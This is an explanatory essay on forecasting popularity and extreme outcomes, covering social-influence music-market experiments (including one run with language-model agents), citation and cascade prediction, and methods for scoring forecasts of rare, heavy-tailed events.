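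### What this means for long-run forecasts

If van de Rijt is right, a forecaster with a good measure of appeal can predict the final ranking better than the early results suggest. His claim concerns the order of the options, and he does not dispute that influence makes market shares unpredictable. Forecasting very large outcomes also requires predicting their size. Two songs of nearly equal appeal can finish in the right order even when one is several times as popular as the other.

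The claim also assumes that people can still find the unpopular options and that the market lasts long enough. Shops, radio stations and recommendation systems limit what people see in ways that Music Lab did not, and a film has only a few weeks in cinemas. Evidence from a live market is mixed. In an earlier experiment, Van de Rijt and others gave zero, one or four donations to crowdfunding projects that had not yet received any. Projects given four donations then collected about eight times as many further donations as those given none, but they did not reach their funding goal more often.

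Popularity also affects what people make. In *Popularity Feedback Constrains Innovation in Cultural Markets*, Gautheron, Marjieh and colleagues (2026) ran 128 parallel markets for small black-and-white images. Each of their 1,008 participants picked one of the latest images, altered it and added the result to the market. In half of the markets, people could see how often others had picked each image. Success was more unequal in those markets (a G of 0.69 against 0.61), the images were less varied, and the starting image influenced later ones for longer. People also made less radical changes, which left fewer alternatives to what was already popular, and a market can correct itself only towards products that exist.

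### Markets of language models

In October 2026, Hashemi and colleagues repeated the design with 168,480 AI agents in place of people. They used 13 language models, each with its own population. Each population had one independent world of 1,440 agents and 16 worlds of 720 agents, eight with weak influence and eight with strong influence. As in Music Lab, weak influence meant visible counts and a random order, and strong influence meant a list sorted by popularity. The researchers told each agent to act as a person of a given age, gender and country with two favourite genres. Each agent saw 48 titles, chose four, read the lyrics and decided whether to recommend each song.

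They measured how far each influence world moved from independent judgment by the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = Σ p_i · ln(p_i / q_i),

where p_i is a song's share in the influence world and q_i its share in the independent one. D is 0 if the two sets of shares are identical. On average, the models' D was about nine times the human level under weak influence and four times under strong influence.

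These ratios make the difference in behaviour look larger than it is. When two sets of shares are close, D grows with the square of the gap between them, so a ninefold D corresponds to a gap about three times as wide. On U, which involves no squaring, the eight models that answer without first reasoning step by step were a little over twice as unpredictable as people, and the five reasoning models were only modestly above the human level. Under strong influence, the eight non-reasoning models had an average U of 0.029, which means 70% of recommendations would have to move to make two typical worlds match, compared with less than 35% for the human worlds.

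Early choices also mattered more. Hashemi and colleagues compared forecasts of a song's popularity based on its appeal in the independent world with forecasts based on its share among the first 30 agents. The table gives the correlations, which for the first 30 are with the choices of all later agents.

| Population | Appeal, weak influence | First 30, weak influence | Appeal, strong influence | First 30, strong influence |
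|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Music Lab) | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| Reasoning models | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Other models | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.34 | 0.93 |

The first 30 agents' choices predicted the outcome better than appeal did for 12 of the 13 models under weak influence and for all 13 under strong influence. In the most extreme case, the small model Gemma 3 4B under strong influence, the correlations were 0.998 for the first 30 agents and 0.12 for appeal. Among people, early choices predicted better than appeal only under strong influence. Part of this contrast comes from sample size. Thirty Music Lab participants made about 40 downloads between them, less than one per song, whereas 30 agents could make up to 120 recommendations.

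The models did not reliably correct themselves either. Under strong influence, the average change in the match between popularity and appeal from the first half of a run to the second was close to zero. Hashemi and colleagues caution that the models might still have corrected themselves in longer runs.

More capable models tended to herd less. The rank correlation between a model's score on a general capability index and its D was −0.85 under strong influence and −0.55 under weak influence. GPT-5 came close to the human level, and under strong influence three of the reasoning models were slightly more predictable than people. None of the 13 models was among the leading ones by the time the paper appeared, so current models may well herd less. However, the models that herded less did not consistently correct themselves.

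Several differences from Music Lab limit the comparison with people. The agents read lyrics instead of hearing music, and they recommended songs instead of downloading them. Each had to assess exactly four songs, while people chose how many to hear. Letting agents assess 12 songs lowered the average D under strong influence from 1.19 to 0.75, which fits Salganik and Watts's suspicion that wider sampling makes a market more predictable. The songs were also new, because the models' training data might have included the original ones. Each population consisted of copies of one model that differed only in their assigned personas, so it may have contained fewer of the stubborn dissenters needed to correct the herd. People also tend to pick songs near the top of any list, even a random one, while most of the models did not. Some of the human herding under strong influence was therefore a habit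 of picking from the top, and people may respond less to popularity itself than the figures suggest.

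## Forecasting from early signs

An early-signal forecast uses the first part of an outcome to predict the rest, which some researchers call "peeking". It is usually much more accurate than a forecast made on the first day. In *Enhancing the prediction of publications' long-term impact using early citations*, Abramo, Cicero and D'Angelo (2025) followed 293,538 publications from 2010–2012 with at least one author in Italy, and measured each one's impact by comparing its citations with the average for its subject and year. Impact after eleven years had a correlation of 0.39 with impact in the year of publication and 0.72 with impact two years after that. In the signal-plus-noise model, a candidate whose signal is three standard deviations above average has a 10% chance of reaching the top 1% if the correlation is 0.39, and a 41% chance if it is 0.72.

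Forecasts improve partly because the early count already includes some of the luck. In Gibrat's process, once a fraction f of the total variance in the logarithm of size has accumulated, the correlation between the logarithms of current and final size is √f. Three calendar years out of twelve would give 0.5. The observed correlation of 0.72 is higher, probably because papers differ in lasting ways that show early and because most papers stop gathering citations as they age.

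Facts known on the first day become less useful for forecasting as the record grows. In the regressions by Abramo and colleagues, the weight on the journal's prestige falls from 0.285 in the first year to 0.049 two years later and to zero two years after that, while the weight on the paper's own citations rises from 0.24 to 0.90. The R² of 0.76 that they report for the first year overstates how well the forecast works. Their degrees of freedom imply a regression without a constant term, in which case R² measures the improvement over predicting zero instead of over predicting the average.

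### How predictable the biggest successes are

Miotto and Altmann (2014), in *Predictability of extreme events in social media*, asked whether an item would pass a given level of attention by a given date. When sizes have heavy tails, predicting a yes-or-no outcome like this is safer than predicting the size.

Their method sorts items into groups by whatever the forecaster knows, ranks the groups by the share of items that succeed, and names items from the top group down. No other rule based on the same information finds more successes for the same number of false alarms, so the result measures the value of the information and not the forecaster's skill. They report it as

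Π = 2 · AUC − 1,

which is 0 for random guesses and 1 for a perfect ranking. With three equal groups in which 30%, 20% and 10% of items succeed, Π is 28%.

| Success | Share of items that succeed | What the forecaster knows | Π |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube video passes 1,000 views in 20 days | 6% | Day of the week | 3% |
| | | Category | 31% |
| | | Views after 3 days | 90% |
| Paper in the journal *PLOS ONE* reaches 7,500 views in two years | 1% | Number of authors | 19% |
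| | | Views after two months | 93% |

The share of named items that succeed can be much lower than Π. If the scores of successes and failures follow bell curves of equal width, a forecaster with a Π of 90% who names as many videos as will succeed is right about 63% of the time. For the papers, Π is higher but the figure is only about 50%, because successes are rarer.

Items with the same early success can diverge widely. Miotto and Altmann picked 120 videos that all had 50 views after two days, and two months later their view counts were very different. Π can be high despite this because most videos never get near the threshold, and early views distinguish them from future hits.

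Π rose with the threshold in all four of Miotto and Altmann's data sets, which also included online discussions and programming questions. They attribute this to groups having different tails. Suppose items in two groups are equally likely to pass some size, but above it κ is 1.2 in the first group and 1.4 in the second. Items in the first group are then 1.6 times as likely to reach ten times that size and 4 times as likely to reach a thousand times that size. If κ were the same in both groups, the ratio would stay constant and a higher threshold would not help. Even where Π rises, the share of correct names can fall, as the comparison of videos and papers shows.

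### Predicting the next doubling

Almost all cascades of shared posts stay small, so a forecaster who always predicts a small final size is usually right but can't tell which cascades will grow. Cheng, Adamic and colleagues (2014), in *Can Cascades be Predicted?*, avoided this problem by predicting whether a photo with k reshares on Facebook would end up above the median final size for all photos that reach k. Random guesses are then right half the time. If final sizes follow a power law with tail exponent κ, this median is 2^(1/κ) · k. They found a density exponent of about 2, so κ is about 1 and the task is roughly to predict whether the cascade will double.

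In one study, researchers used a photo's first five reshares to forecast whether it would reach ten within 28 days of posting. Their data covered 150,572 photos posted in June 2013, each with at least five reshares.

| Information given to the model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The photo and its caption | 56% |
| The person or page that posted it | 64% |
| The network among the first resharers | 67% |
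| The resharers themselves | 73% |
| Timing of views and reshares | 78% |
| Everything | 79.5% |

Predictions became more accurate as cascades grew, so it was easier to predict whether a cascade with 25 reshares would reach 50 than whether one with 5 would reach 10. Some photos started several cascades, which often reached very different sizes, as the same song did in different Music Lab worlds. After seeing a small first portion of each cascade, Cheng and colleagues could predict fairly well which would become the largest.

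However, a cascade must double about ten times to grow from 5 reshares to 5,000. At κ = 1, one cascade in a thousand does so, and forecasting the first doubling well helps little in forecasting the tenth. Cheng and colleagues also took cascades that had all become large and used their first reshares to predict which would keep growing. This was much harder for cascades that reached at least 1,000 reshares than for those that reached 100. Accuracy rose steadily with every extra reshare they observed.

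### What speed leaves unexplained

Timing accounted for most of the predictive accuracy on Facebook, and the same was true on other sites. Shulman, Sharma and Cosley (2016), in *Predictability of Popularity*, repeated the test with songs on Last.fm, photos on Flickr, books on Goodreads and links on Twitter. They used an item's first five adopters to predict whether it would finish in the more popular half, and were right 73% to 83% of the time. A model using only the time until the fifth adoption was about 97% as accurate as the full model. A model trained on the timing at one site also worked on the others, losing at most five percentage points of accuracy.

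The other features transferred badly between sites. Of 25 features of the adopters and their social networks, 12 were associated with higher popularity on some sites and lower popularity on others. When Shulman and colleagues compared only items that had gained exactly five adopters in the same number of days, prediction accuracy fell below 65%.

The forecasts work mainly because things that become popular quickly tend to stay ahead. Fast early adoption could reflect quality, cumulative advantage, or a site's decision to feature the item, and the forecast is equally good in all three cases. Part of the relationship also comes from counting adoptions only up to a fixed number of days after the first one. An item that took 20 of 28 days to gain five adopters had only 8 days left to gain more. The forecasts are good enough for choosing which songs to promote this week, but they don't help anyone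 write a popular song.

It may also matter who the early adopters are. *The wisdom of the few* (Mariani, Gimenez and colleagues, 2020) linked credit card purchases to phone records across a whole country and tried to predict which new shops would be among the top 10% of their type by number of customers. Early visits from people with many contacts were an unreliable sign of success. Restaurants with such a person among their first ten customers had a 13.6% chance of success, against a base rate of 11.4%, and for clothing shops there was no real difference.

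A better sign was a visit from a "discoverer", someone who had been an early customer of shops that later did well more often than chance would explain, given how many shops they visited. Mariani and colleagues identified discoverers from 18 months of purchases, and discoverers' visits predicted success in the following year, especially for restaurants and food shops. The reason is unclear, since discoverers may have good taste or may simply live where new shops tend to thrive.

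### Newman's citation forecasts

Newman's method for citations starts from one cause of popularity that has little to do with merit, the first-mover effect. In network science, the first tenth of papers had an average of 101 citations each, the second tenth 26 and the latest tenth 0.08. Newman therefore compared each paper only with others from the same field and about the same date:

z = (c − average) / standard deviation.

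Here c is the paper's number of citations, and the average and standard deviation are those of papers published around the same time. Newman measured time by order of publication instead of by date because Price's model depends on how many papers came before. In 2008, a 2006 paper by Ohtsuki and others had only 63 citations, but that was 7.2 standard deviations above the average for its time. This was slightly further above average than the most cited paper in the field, which had 2,623 citations. Newman tentatively predicted that the 2006 paper would become influential, and by 2013 it had 437 citations.

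Newman (2013), in *Prediction of highly cited papers*, recounted the citations of all 2,407 papers in the original data after five years. He left out papers with fewer than five citations in 2008, since one or two quick citations can give a very new paper an enormous score, and chose the fifty with the highest scores. He compared these with 100 random sets of fifty papers, each with the same total citations in 2008 as the chosen fifty (10,356).

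| Papers | Median new citations, 2008–2013 | Median growth in citation count |
|---|---|---|
| Fifty with the highest scores | 238 | 5.24-fold |
| Random sets with the same total | 15.7 | 2.23-fold |
| Fifty most cited in 2008 | 376 | 2.48-fold |
| All 2,407 | 10 | 2.00-fold |

The fifty papers that already had the most citations gained more than the chosen fifty. Under cumulative advantage, a paper with many citations should gain many more, and anyone can forecast that from current counts. Newman wanted papers that would do better than their current counts implied, so this result doesn't defeat the method. The most cited papers barely outgrew the field, while the chosen ones grew about twice as fast. A forecaster who only wants to name the most cited papers of the next five years should still use current counts.

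The comparison with the random sets exaggerates the method's success. Newman matched the sets on total citations, not paper by paper, and when citations are heavy-tailed, two or three famous papers can account for most of the total. The medians and growth rates suggest that a typical paper in the random sets began with about 13 citations and a typical chosen paper with about 56. The chosen papers gained roughly three times as many new citations per existing citation as the random sets did, which is impressive but far less than the fifteenfold gap between 238 and 15.7.

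The test also covers only Newman's own field. One of his own papers, which went from 65 citations to 901, has the highest score among the twenty he lists. He chose the five-citation cut-off after the five years had passed, so he had not published the list of fifty papers beforehand. None of this makes the result wrong, but a test by someone else in another field would be more convincing.

Eger, Li and colleagues (2019) took a first step towards one. They scored about 17,000 papers on machine learning and language processing from June 2017 to December 2018, comparing each paper's citations with those of papers published within ten days of it. The paper on BERT, a language model that soon became a standard tool, ranked second among the language papers with only 20 citations, ahead of a paper with 261. The top language paper, with 18 citations, was the report of a competition on detecting emotions.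 The competition's entrants quickly cite such reports, so a high score can reflect a brief burst of citations rather than a lasting one. Eger and colleagues did not later check how the rest of their list fared.

### A model of a paper's whole life

Newman's score ranks papers but doesn't predict how many citations each will get. Wang, Song and Barabási (2013), in *Quantifying Long-Term Scientific Impact*, tried to forecast that number from cumulative advantage, ageing and fitness. Ageing makes a paper's citation rate rise and then fade, following a log-normal curve. Fitness represents how strongly other researchers respond to the paper.

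Write c for a paper's citations after t years, m for a constant that gives new papers a chance of a first citation, λ for its fitness relative to other papers, and P(t) for the ageing curve. The rate of new citations is then λ · (c + m) · P(t). Dividing by c + m and adding up over time gives ln((c + m)/m) = λ · Φ((ln t − μ)/σ), so

c = m · (e^(λ · Φ((ln t − μ)/σ)) − 1).

The parameter μ sets how soon the citations come, and σ sets how long they continue. Wang, Song and Barabási set m at 30. Over time Φ approaches 1, so the total a paper will ever receive is 30 · (e^λ − 1), which depends only on its fitness λ. A paper with λ = 1 gets about 52 citations in total, and one with λ = 3 gets about 570.

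They tested the model on physics papers from the 1960s. They estimated λ, μ and σ from each paper's first five years and gave each forecast a range to allow for errors in those estimates. Thirty years after publication, 93.5% of the papers were within their ranges. Three older growth models underestimated more than half of the papers by over two standard deviations.

A paper's citation count can fall inside the forecast range because the forecast is good or because the range is wide, and a range based on five years of citations is often very wide. The next table shows two invented papers that follow the formula exactly. Paper A has λ = 2, μ = 1.61 and σ = 1, and paper B has λ = 4, μ = 2.54 and σ = 1.37.

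| Citations after | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years | 4 years | 5 years | 30 years | Forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper A | 3 | 13 | 25 | 38 | 52 | 176 | 192 |
| Paper B | 4 | 13 | 24 | 37 | 52 | 539 | 1,608 |

Nobody could tell the two papers apart after five years, because real citation counts fluctuate by much more than one citation. The early record fits both a good paper that is about to fade and an excellent one that is still gathering pace, but the exponential in the formula makes their eventual citation totals differ eightfold.

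Wang, Mei and Hicks (2014) repeated the analysis in *Comment on "Quantifying long-term scientific impact"* and found this problem in 14.75% of papers, where the fitted μ was above 5, the fitted λ was above 10, and the forecast errors were enormous. With time in years, μ = 5 means that a paper's citations typically arrive about 150 years after publication, and λ = 10 means that it eventually receives about 660,000 citations. They concluded that the model forecast long-term citations less accurately than the short-term count alone did.

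The model's creators answered in *Response to comment on "Quantifying long-term scientific impact"* (2014) that this was overfitting, which standard methods can prevent by pulling extreme estimates towards typical values. They added that the model predicts better than the short-term count even without that correction. The two sides may disagree because they measure accuracy differently. A few absurd forecasts can greatly increase the average error but hardly change the share of papers whose outcomes fall within the predicted ranges.

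The correction is sensible for most papers but makes the most highly cited ones harder to identify. When a record fits both A and B, the correction favours A, because a fitness of 4 is rare, so the few papers that really are like B get forecasts that are far too low. Wang, Song and Barabási found that early and late citations are correlated for most papers, but that the correlation breaks down for those with the most citations in the long run. Miotto and Altmann found the most extreme successes easier to predict, but they were separating successes from everything else over at most two years. Ranking the successes against one another over decades is harder.

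The model also leaves out revivals of interest in older papers. Superconductivity papers gained a burst of citations after high-temperature superconductors were discovered in the 1980s, and citations of Erdős and Rényi's work on random networks rose sharply four decades after its publication. Golosovsky objects that the model assumes citations grow in proportion to their current number, whereas they grow faster than that. Allowing for this would take another parameter, which would worsen overfitting to short records. *Long-term Scientific Impact Revisited* (2021), however, finds the model remarkably good for two classes of papers.

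### Recent forecasts of citations and breakouts

The newest citation forecasts try to do without early citations. In *LLM4Impact*, Cao, Flicke and colleagues (2026) trained a system to predict citations from a paper's text, authors, venue, references and date, using a data set of two million papers from 2005–2020. Its predictions of citations plus one were typically off by a factor of 1.8 for the count one year after publication and 2.2 for the count after five years. For papers from 2018–2020, later than any it had trained on, the five-year factor was 2.4. Language models not trained on the task were typically off by a factor of five or more. Because most papers have few citations, these averages are a poor guide to accuracy on highly cited ones.

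One part of the system adjusts each forecast for the paper's field and date, much as Newman's score does. Removing it raised the average error by about 10%, nearly as much as removing the language model (13%). The language model may have been trained on later discussion of famous papers. Cao and colleagues reply that models not yet trained for this task forecast so badly that they can't be recalling citation counts. This argument is weak, because a model that is poor at stating citation counts may still contain information about a paper's fame that further training can make usable.

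A paper's text alone gives a weaker signal than its citations two years after publication. *MIRAI* (2026) cites an earlier model that forecast citations from text and reached a rank correlation of 0.436 for computational linguistics. This is close to the 0.39 that Abramo and colleagues found for citations in the publication year and far below the 0.72 they found for two years later, although the papers and measures differ.

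Choosing a model by its average error can be a mistake when forecasting breakouts. In *Predicting Talent Breakout Rate using Twitter and TV data* (2025, first presented in 2020), Bilguun and Fukuda forecast which Japanese entertainers would be mentioned on Twitter at least 20% more often three months later. The model with the lowest average error found 13% of the top 500 breakouts, while a simple neural network with a 28% higher average error found 58%. A model can keep its average error low by predicting little change for everyone, but such predictions miss breakouts.

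The best models' predictions were correct for only 46% of the 500 people they ranked highest, and Bilguun and Fukuda give no base rate to compare this with. They also removed everyone with 5,000 or more mentions as outliers, so the test left out the biggest stars.

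## Judging forecasts of extreme outcomes

Someone who forecasts catastrophes or very large successes may wait a whole career for one to happen, so the records of good and bad forecasters can look almost the same. By comparison, a weather forecaster who gives the chance of rain every day builds up a useful track record within a year.

### How many questions it takes to tell 3% from 1%

Suppose that two people answer a series of independent yes-or-no questions about catastrophes. One always says 3%, the other always says 1%, and 3% is right. To compare them, divide the probability that the first forecaster gave to everything that happened by the probability that the second gave to it. Each catastrophe multiplies this likelihood ratio by 3, and each question without one multiplies it by 0.97/0.99, or about 0.98. The average question therefore adds

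0.03 · ln(0.03/0.01) + 0.97 · ln(0.97/0.99) ≈ 0.013

to the logarithm of the ratio. Evidence of 20 to 1 means a logarithm of ln 20, or about 3.0, which takes about 230 questions. If 1% is right instead, it takes about 325.

| Right forecast | Wrong forecast | Questions needed for evidence of 20 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10% | 20 |
| 3% | 1% | 230 |
| 0.3% | 0.1% | 2,300 |
| 0.03% | 0.01% | 23,000 |

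In every row, the evidence reaches 20 to 1 after six or seven catastrophes, however many questions that takes. These figures are averages, so after 230 questions the forecaster who says 3% has only about an even chance of being 20 to 1 ahead, and needs nearly a thousand questions for a 95% chance.

A cleverer scoring method can't shorten the wait. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, point to the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which shows that no test between two fixed forecasts has more power than one that uses the likelihood ratio. Common scores can also make the difference between forecasts look trivial. The Brier score is the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. In this example, the forecaster who says 3% averages 0.0291 and the one who says 1% averages 0.0295. Lower scores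 are better, but a forecaster who always said 0% would still average 0.0300.

The calculation also assumes that the questions are independent. A hundred questions about whether a hundred banks will fail this year may all depend on one financial crisis, in which case they provide little more evidence than a single question. If only one question comes up each year, 230 questions take 230 years. Riley put the chance of a geomagnetic storm of −850 nT at 12% per decade, while Moriña and colleagues put it at 0.92%. Settling even this thirteenfold disagreement would take about 150 years if Riley is right and 320 if he is wrong. Tests on startups avoid the long wait because thousands of companies can succeed or fail at the same time.

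### When a correct extreme call is a bad sign

With so little evidence available, people tend to trust whoever predicted the last big surprise. Denrell and Fang (2010) argue in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* that such a success may indicate poor judgement. According to NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*, they reason that extreme outcomes are so rare that people who weigh all the available information seldom predict them. People who overreact to signals predict them more often, so they are sometimes right.

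In a signal-plus-noise model where the signal and the outcome have a correlation of 0.5, and both are measured in standard deviations from the average, the best forecast is half the signal, because on average half of any unusual reading is noise. Another forecaster sees the same signal and predicts an outcome equal to it.

| | Forecasts half the signal | Forecasts the whole signal |
|---|---|---|
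| Average squared error, all cases | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Average squared error, outcomes above 2 | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| Share of outcomes above 2 that the forecaster put above 2 | under 0.1% | 18% |

The second forecaster makes nearly all of the correct extreme predictions, but does no better overall than someone who always predicts the average. Choosing an adviser by looking for correct extreme predictions would therefore lead to the second forecaster, who is the wrong choice.

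Denrell and Fang tested the idea in two laboratory experiments and on the *Wall Street Journal*'s survey of economic forecasters, and report that all three results are consistent with it. Denrell told Warwick Business School that the laboratory participants who made wild predictions were those with a high tolerance for risk and for being out of step with others. The survey data covered three years of quarterly forecasts of interest rates and inflation. Denrell (2013) writes in *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* that the forecasters closest to conventional wisdom were the most accurate overall.

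Denrell and Fang counted an outcome as extreme if it was more than 20% above or below the average prediction, in a passage quoted by a critical post on the investing blog Daily Speculations. For those outcomes, they calculated how often each forecaster had also been more than 20% away from the average. This share had a correlation of 0.53 with the forecaster's average error, so forecasters who predicted more of the extreme outcomes tended to be less accurate overall. Sung Won Sohn, for example, correctly predicted high inflation when the consensus was low, but he had ranked 43rd and 49th of 55 forecasters in the two previous periods. He credited his prediction to a visit to a Californian manufacturer that couldn't keep up with demand for $250 jeans.

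The blog objects that forecasters who often stray from the average will naturally have larger errors. This is close to the mechanism Denrell and Fang propose, so it explains the correlation without undermining their conclusion. The blog's objection to the short record, from mid-2002 to mid-2005, is stronger. All 55 forecasters faced the same interest rates and inflation, so there can have been only a few independent surprises.

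Denrell's claim that successful bold predictions "don't signal the competence of the predictor at all" is stronger than the data support. A correlation of 0.53 accounts for 28% of the variation in average error, so some forecasters could have been both bold and good. The argument also assumes that signals are weak. If the correlation between signal and outcome were 0.9, the best forecaster would forecast outcomes above 2 in 1.3% of cases and would usually be right about them. A correct extreme forecast is good evidence of skill in fields where skilled people can predict such outcomes, and weak or even negative evidence elsewhere.

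### The forecaster's dilemma

Judging forecasters only on the disasters that happened makes it worthwhile to always predict disaster. Lerch and colleagues call this the forecaster's dilemma, and illustrate it with the trial of six scientists and a government official over their failure to warn the public of the 2009 earthquake that killed 309 people in L'Aquila, Italy. A court convicted all seven of involuntary manslaughter in October 2012. Italy's supreme court acquitted the scientists three years later.

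They demonstrate this with 10,000 simulated cases. Each outcome is the sum of a part that a skilled forecaster can know, with variance 1/3, and noise with variance 2/3. The perfect forecaster knows the first part and predicts it. The uninformed forecaster always predicts the average, 0. The extremist knows as much as the perfect forecaster but adds 2.5 to every forecast.

| Forecaster | Average squared error, all cases | Average squared error, largest 5% of outcomes |
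|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Uninformed | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The extremist forecaster scores ten times worse than the perfect forecaster over all cases but better on the largest 5% of outcomes. The extremist still scores better on the largest outcomes when both give full probability distributions instead of single numbers.

Selecting cases by their outcome changes which forecast gets the best score. A *proper* score is one on which forecasters do best, on average, by stating what they believe. Suppose that someone multiplies a proper score by a weight w(y) that depends on the outcome y, such as 1 for extreme outcomes and 0 for the rest. A forecaster who believes in the density g(y) then does best by reporting a density proportional to w(y) · g(y). If a yes-or-no forecast of a disaster is scored only when the disaster happens, a forecaster who believes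 it has a 1% chance does best by saying 100%.

The effect also appears in real forecasts. Lerch and colleagues compared four statistical models of American economic growth and inflation from 1985 to mid-2011. A model whose parameters could change over time performed best over all quarters, but a simpler model with fixed parameters looked better in the roughly 10% of quarters with the weakest growth. In the quarters with the highest inflation, all four models seemed to forecast inflation more accurately four quarters ahead than for the current quarter, although forecasts should get less accurate further ahead.

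The dilemma is mild when outcomes are highly predictable, because a perfect forecaster can then predict most extremes. It is severe for earthquakes and economic crises, which are much harder to predict. Selecting cases by the forecast instead of the outcome avoids this problem. For example, an evaluator can collect every case in which a forecaster gave an event at least a 20% chance, then check whether the events happened about as often as the forecasts implied.

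### Scores that concentrate on the tail

A judge who cares mainly about large events can still use every case, but give more weight to the part of each forecast that concerns large sizes. One way is the threshold-weighted continuous ranked probability score:

twCRPS = ∫ w(z) · (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz.

Here F(z) is the forecast chance that the outcome is at most z, and 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if it was and 0 if it wasn't. The score adds up the Brier scores for the question "will the outcome exceed z?" over all sizes z, weighted by w(z). Setting w(z) to 1 above a threshold r and 0 below it keeps only the questions about sizes above r. Cases without a large event still count, because a forecaster who gave a large event a high chance gets a worse score when none happens. The score therefore stays proper, and in the simulation the perfect forecaster again ranked first, with 0.018 against 0.575 for the extremist.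 But the uninformed forecaster scored 0.019, so a short record could hardly distinguish the perfect forecaster from the uninformed one.

The score has a more serious weakness in short records. If no outcome exceeds r, it depends only on the forecast:

∫ (1 − F(z))² dz, over all z above r.

When no event exceeds the threshold r, this score is lower, and therefore better, for a forecast with a lighter tail, even if the true tail is heavy. Suppose that two forecasters agree on the chance p of exceeding r, but one uses a tail exponent κ of 1.4 above r and the other uses 3. Their scores in a quiet period are 0.56 · p² · r and 0.20 · p² · r, so the second is ahead until a large event occurs. Lerch and colleagues simulated samples of 100 cases from a heavy-tailed distribution and compared a partly correct forecast with one whose tail was too light. As they raised the threshold, the test based on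 this score favored the light tail more often. They conclude that weighted scores generally have little advantage over ordinary ones for telling forecasts apart.

When κ is 1 or less, the unweighted score has an infinite average, and so does any weighted score that keeps the whole upper tail. Scoring forecasts of the logarithm of size avoids this, but it also makes a miss of a million deaths count for less.

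### Checking the tail directly

Scores rank forecasters, but the top-ranked forecaster can still be unreliable. When a calibrated forecaster gives events a 10% probability, about 10% of them happen. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Koh and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to outcomes above a high threshold t and splits it into two checks.

The *occurrence* check divides the number of outcomes above t by the sum of the forecast chances of exceeding t. The ratio should be close to 1. The *severity* check locates each outcome above t within the forecast distribution of sizes above t. A forecaster who uses κ = 1.4 expects half of the attacks that kill at least 100 people to kill fewer than 164. If three quarters of them kill more than 164, the forecast tail is too light.

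A forecaster needs to pass both the occurrence check and the severity check. Someone who has exactly the right κ but gives every large event ten times its true chance passes the severity check and fails the occurrence check. Someone who forecasts the right number of large events on average, but at the wrong times, can pass the occurrence check and still badly underestimate how large the events will be. Looking only at outcomes above t does not recreate the forecaster's dilemma here, because exaggerating the chance of a large event pushes the occurrence ratio below 1.

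Allen and colleagues tested the method on 81,548 one-day rainfall forecasts for 112 stations in central Europe in 2017 and 2018. They compared two statistical corrections of the raw weather model. By average score, the one that assumed a logistic distribution was about 1% more accurate than the one that assumed a generalised extreme value distribution. But the logistic version's tail was much too light, and a user who looked only at the usual scores and checks would have missed this. The generalised extreme value version was better calibrated in the tail, though not perfectly. At 15 millimetres the severity test showed no significant miscalibration (p = 0.83), but the occurrence test gave p = 0.04. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) adds a tail calibration requirement to the training of forecast models.

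About one rainfall measurement in 200 exceeded 15 millimetres, so this check included roughly 400 large cases, far more than the handful a forecaster of wars or pandemics will have.

### Why no score can identify the tail

Even unlimited data would not produce a score that reliably penalises the wrong tail. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, prove this for every proper score. Let G be the true distribution and F one with a heavier tail. Mix a small share λ of F into G:

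F_λ = λF + (1 − λ)G.

However small λ is, the mixture has the heavier tail, because F dominates far enough out. But the mixture's expected score is worse than that of G by at most

λ/(1 − λ) · D,

where D is the amount by which G would lose to F if F were the truth. Since D doesn't depend on λ, the gap shrinks to nothing as λ does. Suppose that G is an exponential with an average of 1, that F is a power law with κ = 1.4 above 1, and that λ is one in a thousand. The penalty for the wrong tail is then at most about a thousandth of D. Yet the mixture gives an outcome above 100 a chance of about 1 in 630,000, while the true chance is below 1 in 10^43.

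A good score will eventually reveal the error in any fixed wrong forecast. But the theorem shows that a badly wrong tail has no guaranteed minimum penalty, so for a record of any length there is a forecast with such a tail that the score can't detect. Allen and colleagues show that combining several scores does not solve the problem. Their own checks have a related limit in practice, since a forecaster can apply them only at thresholds that the data reach.

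The result is less of a problem for quantities short of the extreme tail. Brehmer and Strokorb note that κ is often only a tool for estimating something else, such as the size that one case in a hundred exceeds. A score can assess forecasts of that threshold. It can also assess forecasts of the average size beyond it, which insurers call the expected shortfall, if the forecaster states both numbers.

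### A standard test that fails under heavy tails

Researchers who compare two forecasts usually test whether the difference in their scores could be due to chance. The Diebold–Mariano test, a standard tool in economics, divides the average difference between the two forecasts' losses across cases by its standard error. If the result is above 1.96 or below −1.96, the researcher concludes that one forecast is better. When the forecasts are equally good, the test should wrongly lead to this conclusion 5% of the time.

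The 5% figure assumes that the differences have a finite variance. In *Heavy Tails and Predictive Ability Testing*, Frederiksen, Matsui and Pedersen (2026) simulated differences between two equally good forecasts, with κ between 1 and 2, where the variance is infinite. In the table, nine in ten of the very large differences go against the same forecast. The remedy in the last two columns is described below.

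| κ of the differences | Standard test, 1,000 cases | Standard test, 100,000 cases | Subsampling, 1,000 cases | Subsampling, 100,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 71% | 71% | 50% | 15% |
| 1.3 | 35% | 33% | 15% | 6% |
| 1.5 | 18% | 16% | 8% | 5% |
| 1.9 | 8% | 6% | 5% | 4% |

At κ = 1.1, the standard test wrongly favors one of two equally good forecasts about 70% of the time, and a hundred times more data does not change this rate. This happens when one forecast usually does slightly better but occasionally does far worse. Most records contain too few of its enormous losses, which makes the forecast look better than it is and the standard error too small. When large differences are equally likely to favor either forecast, the test's error rate is between 3% and 8%.

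Squaring errors makes the problem more common because it halves κ. Errors with κ = 3, the value for stock index swings, have finite variance, but their squares have κ = 1.5 and infinite variance. Below κ = 1, where the differences have no average, the test rejects less than 5% of the time, no matter how many cases it uses.

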